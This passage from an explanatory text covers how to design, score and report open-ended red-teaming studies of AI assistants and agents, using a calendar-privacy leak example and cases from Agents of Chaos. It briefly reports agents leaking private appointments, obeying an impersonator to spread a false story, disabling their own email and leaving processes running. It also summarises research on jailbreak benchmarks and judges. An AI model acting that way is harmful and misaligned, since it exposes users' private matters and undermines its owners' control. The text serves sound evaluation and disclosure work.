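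To recreate the situation, the office sets up a new mailbox with a private medical appointment and a meeting that clashes with it, then has someone ask the assistant, in their own words, to move the meeting. If the assistant leaks the appointment in 15 per cent of replays but in none of the recreations, the leak may depend on a detail of the original, such as a note in the assistant's memory.

To confirm the general pattern, the office brings in new people and changes the facts. The private matter could be a job interview or a meeting with a divorce lawyer, and the assistant could reveal it in an out-of-office message. Failures in these tests would show that the assistant discloses private reasons when it explains a change of plan. Of the three results, this one is the most useful for deciding whether to trust the assistant. It is also the only one the office can still check after the original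 model is gone, because it can look for the same pattern in the model's successor.

*Agents of Chaos* contains examples of the last two. After the false alarm about the endless exchange, the researchers tried to produce a real one. In the first of four attempts, they told Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. In another, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and posted its source code to compare the two, but sorted out the confusion in six minutes. No attempt produced an endless conversation, but two revealed a related weakness by leaving background processes with no instruction to stop.

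There is stronger evidence that the impersonation can be repeated. On 19 February, after Ash had recovered from the first attack, Shapira used the same method to pose as its owner and got Ash to spread a false story. The weakness was still there after the recovery and could be used for a different purpose. But the same research group repeated the attack on the same agent, so the result doesn't show how other agents would respond.

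### From a finding to a test item

Once the office understands the leak, it can build the 50 scheduling requests described earlier. It first finds which details, such as the notes from earlier days or the doctor's message, the leak depends on by removing one at a time and rerunning the request. If the leak occurs in 15 per cent of runs, 20 reruns would miss it by chance 4 per cent of the time, so a proper test takes at least 20 reruns for each detail, or 100 for five details.

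Next it varies the remaining details. Fifty copies with different names would mostly repeat the same test, so the requests should differ in who is asking, what the private matter is and where the assistant could reveal it. In some of them, disclosure should be the right answer, for instance because Maria has asked the assistant to tell her manager why she will be away. Otherwise an assistant that never explained anything would get a perfect score.

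The scoring rule has to cover everything the assistant sends, including invitations. A search for the name of the illness would miss a phrase like "her chemotherapy", so the office might use a language model as the judge and compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample of passes and failures.

Finally, the office withholds some variants from the developer. Suppose it shares 35 requests and withholds 15, with different kinds of private information in each group. The next version leaks on one of the 35 shared requests and five of the 15 withheld ones. If all the requests were independent and equally difficult, at least five of the six leaks would fall among the withheld requests by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer has probably taught the assistant to handle the shared requests more than to protect private information in general. The previous version's results on the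 same 15 would show whether they were simply harder.

HELM Safety used a rougher version of this process to turn the human attacks that Anthropic collected in 2022 into a fixed set, with one item for each attack. The set includes the many attempts that testers rated as unsuccessful, so it is closer to an archive of what people tried than to a collection of findings. The fixed prompts also can't adapt to a new model's replies. A tester's third message responded to what a 2022 model had just said, and a newer model would have said something different. The set is now listed as saturated, meaning that current models can handle these old attacks, but this reveals little about what the same people would try today.

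Gray Swan draws on its public competitions for private benchmarks, so each new contest can supply attacks that worked on recent models. These attacks aren't completely secret, because the contestants know what they wrote and a developer whose model took part may have the attacks in its own logs. Outsiders could check part of the work if Gray Swan published retired items with their original transcripts and the judge's reasons.

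## What should a report of an open-ended study contain?

A good record of one finding lets other people check it, but to judge a whole study they also need to know who the testers were, how long they tried and what happened to the attempts that failed. Published reports often leave this out. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude, and the group of models at the hacker convention DEF CON. They found published examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six, and a full set of attacks for one. None of the organisers had published the complete cost. Every exercise revealed problems, and none led a developer to hold back a model. The accounts of repairs were often too vague to show whether the repairs had worked. The six cases came from public reports and news stories, so they are not a sample of the whole industry.

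A much larger review in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reporting is still uneven. It covered 228 exercises and methods, 38 run by people and 190 automated. Some researchers print their testers' instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing any instructions.

The omission matters if instructions change the results, and the same researchers tested whether they do. They took the instructions that five organisations, including Anthropic and Meta, had written for human testers, and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacking program then produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and ran them on five models, making 22,500 attempts. Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful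 attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined it.

The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other differences between the organisations' texts. The tester was also a program, whereas a person might ignore a badly worded brief. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret results without knowing what instructions the testers were given. That is nearly right for claims about how often a failure occurs, but a claim that a failure exists doesn't depend on the tester's brief.

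### Questions for before, during and after

The 2024 review ends with a list of questions for organisers. Before an exercise, Feffer and colleagues want organisers to specify the model version, its safeguards and the threat, and to say whether they aim to illustrate a few weaknesses, find a broad range or assess a particular one. Organisers should also define success, and explain how they chose the testers and what incentives those testers have. The questions about the exercise itself cover instructions, time, computing power, access to the model, and permitted methods and tools. Afterwards, organisers should say who may read the results, why they are withholding anything, who will make the repairs and how the repairs will be checked.

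Based on these questions, they say every report should at least state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what repairs followed, and any other evaluations of the same system.

The minimum is not enough for an open-ended study, because it leaves out who did the testing and how the organisers chose the cases they describe. Goals set in advance also suit such a study poorly. Shapira set out to test whether the agent Ash would reveal a secret. Judged by that goal, the test found no failure, even though it ended with Ash disabling its own email. A report should therefore record the original goal and when and why it changed.

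### What carries over from fixed tests

Ulurmak and Kurban propose six elements without which a safety protocol is hard to interpret:

- a list of the behaviours that count as harmful
- the attacker's access to the system
- the number of attempts and the rule for stopping
- the judge, and how it treats refusals and partial answers
- the cost of the safeguards to ordinary users, including needless refusals
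- the model's version, system prompt, settings and tool permissions

Most of these apply unchanged to open-ended studies. The list of harmful behaviours needs to be looser, since testers may find something not on it. If they add a category in the second week, the report should say so, because nobody was looking for that failure in the first week. The report should also cover needless refusals, which are easy to forget when testers are rewarded for eliciting harmful behaviour.

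*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a more detailed but narrower standard, for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts and wrote a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, the scoring, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. They treat red-teaming as a separate method, so much of the checklist needs adapting for open-ended studies. For example, the number of test items is not very informative when testers write their own, and an average score is even less so.

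The criteria on interpretation apply best to open-ended studies. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether anyone involved disagreed with it, and how much time they had to consider the results before release. These details matter even more for an open-ended study than for a benchmark, because the organisers have more freedom to decide what the results mean. For example, if two testers thought a supposed leak was harmless, the report should include that.

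### A reporting list for free-form studies

Neither benchmark checklist covers testers' pay or the selection of cases, which can both distort an open-ended study. The list below adds them.

| Item | What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and threat | What the organisers wanted to learn, about which users or attackers, and how the aim changed | Reading a search for examples as a survey |
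| Instructions | The full brief, with its examples and definitions | Assuming a subject is safe when the brief steered testers away from it |
| Participants and pay | Skills, languages, ties to the developer, and what earned money | Mistaking the testers' blind spots for the model's strengths |
| Access and version | Model, settings, tools and safeguards, with the date of every change | Blaming a product for a fault in a test copy |
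| Hours and attempts | Totals for each person, including those who dropped out | Giving a quiet afternoon the weight of a quiet month |
| Stopping rule | What ended the study, and when the organisers chose that rule | Inflating a rate by stopping at a failure |
| Selection of cases | The number of findings and the reason for describing these ones | Taking the most striking cases as typical |
| Judges | Their criterion, expertise and agreement before discussion | Treating one person's opinion as settled |
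| Failed attempts | How many, of what kind, and how the system responded | Thinking that an attack is easier than it is |
| Reruns | The number of repeats and their results | Confusing a rare failure with a regular one |
| Disclosure | When the developer learned of each finding, and its reply | Publishing a danger that nobody has had time to repair |
| Fixes | What changed, and who tested it again | Assuming that a reported fault is a repaired one |
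| Claims not made | What the evidence can't support | Quoting one failure as a failure rate |

The stopping rule looks like a formality, but it can more than double a reported rate. Suppose an organiser brings in new testers one at a time, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious failure, and stops after the first success. The organiser then divides one failure by the number of testers. If the first tester succeeds, the result is 100 per cent. If the fifth is the first to succeed, it is 20 per cent. For a true chance p, the average result over many such studies is

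(p/(1 − p)) × ln(1/p) = (0.1/0.9) × 2.303 ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent.

Fixing the number of testers in advance removes this error. An organiser who needs to stop early for safety can instead report how many testers it took.

High agreement between judges can also mislead. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 of 1,040 responses (89 per cent), but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had counted as successful attacks. When most responses are plain refusals, judges can agree on nearly all responses and still disagree about most of the successful attacks. A report should therefore also give the agreement on the responses that at least one judge flagged.

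Wan and colleagues also recommend stating whether an attack counts as successful whenever the model obeys the request or only when the answer could cause harm. Their annotator used both rules, depending on the subject. Steps for making a weapon counted even if they wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do damage. They advise reporting the judges' expertise too, because someone who can tell whether code would run may still accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country.

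The last item in the list states which claims the study supports, as Kaur advises, and takes only a few sentences. Maria's office might write that its study shows release 2.3 can disclose a private illness in a calendar invitation. The office would add that the study doesn't estimate how often this happens, that all six testers wrote in English, and that nobody tried the phone app.

A standard reporting list constrains red teams less than a testing protocol does, since testers can still change their goals every hour as long as someone notes the change. Experienced teams may still worry that a list will narrow their work. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and leave open how far organisations should standardise their methods in order to communicate findings clearly. Taking notes also takes time, and a tester who stops to fill in a form may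 lose track of the conversation. Software that records attempts automatically solves much of this problem, because the tester then only has to explain changes of goal.

### What *Agents of Chaos* reports

Of the items on this list, *Agents of Chaos* best covers purpose, access and the claims it doesn't make. Shapira and colleagues state that they aren't estimating failure rates, describe the agents' tools and permissions, name the models and give the date of the software upgrade. Each case begins with its objective, method and outcome, so readers can see where the result departed from the plan. Five of the sixteen cases describe attacks that failed.

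The main gap in Shapira and colleagues' report is how much effort the testers made. The report gives the number of testers and the length of the study, but its description of the procedure doesn't include each person's hours or attempts. Shapira and colleagues also didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so a reader can't tell whether an attack worked on the third try or the thirtieth.

The paper is also weak on case selection and judging. Shapira and colleagues call the main cases representative and say each illustrates a distinct way of failing. That explains why they included each case, but not how many similar episodes they left out. The researchers judged their own findings. Two outsiders could have read the sixteen transcripts without seeing the researchers' conclusions, and the paper could have reported where they disagreed.

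Shapira and colleagues do disclose that one case took place after the two weeks, which is relevant to the stopping rule. A log with one line per session, giving the date, tester, agent, aim and result, would have filled most of the gaps. It would have been easiest to keep during the study, because some failed attempts may now exist only in people's memories.

### What developers report

A developer usually publishes its test results in a system card, also called a model report, when it releases a model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. They chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available.

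Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one of the three reports, and the other seven were met by none. No developer printed an example question, gave full details of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Different reports did best on different criteria, so each developer could have improved its report by copying the others. Reed and colleagues sent draft assessments to the developers, which let them point out mistakes.

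In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier version had not shown o3's improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader would have needed to know the test well to see why that mattered.

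Reed and colleagues left red-teaming out of their comparison because STREAM doesn't cover it. The reporting list still applies to parts of a newer card. For example, OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports the number of attempts and the origin of its fixed attacks, which helps with two items on the list.

### Openness without publishing the attack

A complete report of an open-ended study may include attacks that still work. Developers give this as a reason to withhold results, and Feffer and colleagues accept in their 2024 review that published examples could inspire attackers. They add that a full release could overwhelm readers with data. Developers also want to keep test questions from leaking into training data, and some details of their systems are trade secrets.

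Feffer and colleagues reply that red-teaming covers only some risks, so people who depend on a model need enough detail to judge whether the testers examined the risks that concern them. They want reports to name any major area that the testers knowingly left untested. They also want reports to give the cost, which reveals little to an attacker and helps outside groups plan their own tests. A list of untested areas might give an attacker ideas, but an untested area isn't necessarily weak. A broad label such as "languages other than English" would tell users what they need to know without pointing to a particular flaw.

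Disclosure and security conflict mostly over a small part of the reporting list. Publishing working prompts, the transcripts that contain them, and sometimes detailed instructions can be dangerous. Reporting hours, pay, judges, stopping rules and the number of failed attempts rarely is, so security concerns don't justify omitting all of these.

For the dangerous part, organisers have several options.

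Testers can delay publication and tell the developer first. Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal its training data, then published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product only after the paper came out. The deadline seems to have mattered more than the private warning, although a single case can't establish that. Delay works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

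A summary describes the failure and its consequences but leaves out the words that caused it. This is often enough to warn users, but nobody can reproduce the finding from it. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one example from a private test, with dangerous details removed if necessary. One example gives readers a sense of the whole test while exposing very little of it.

Under **restricted access**, outside experts see the full material but agree to limits on what they can publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and auditors publish a shortened report and give the complete one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. It also proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and expire when those conditions change. An open-ended study could use the same rule, so that anyone reading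 the report after a major update knows the findings may no longer apply.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer show anything it leaves out of its report to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The public still can't see the omitted evidence, but it no longer has to rely only on the developer's word that it exists.

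Restricted access and independent review both depend on reviewers being free to disagree. Brundage and colleagues report that developers now usually grant outside access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that developers can influence what reviewers examine, when they do it and what they publish. Their proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more auditing. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own tests.

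### From advice to rules

Governments have been quicker to call for tests than to settle how developers should report them. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but left federal agencies to write the guidelines for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

McCaslin and colleagues note that Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice relies on tests for dangerous capabilities. When they published STREAM in 2025, there was still no widely used standard for documenting such tests. A company can therefore run the tests it has promised but publish too little for an outsider to assess them. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends guidelines for sharing red-team findings openly while accounting for possible misuse.

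Reporting a finding also achieves little if the developer has no procedure for acting on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chip maker NVIDIA 10 per cent on this point, because its framework provides for acting only on findings about risks the company had already specified. The assessment recommends open-ended red-teaming, and says that when a new risk is found, the company should reconsider the other kinds of harm it might affect. In Maria's office, someone would then respond to the leaked invitation by also checking the assistant's out-of-office messages, and the report would include what they found.
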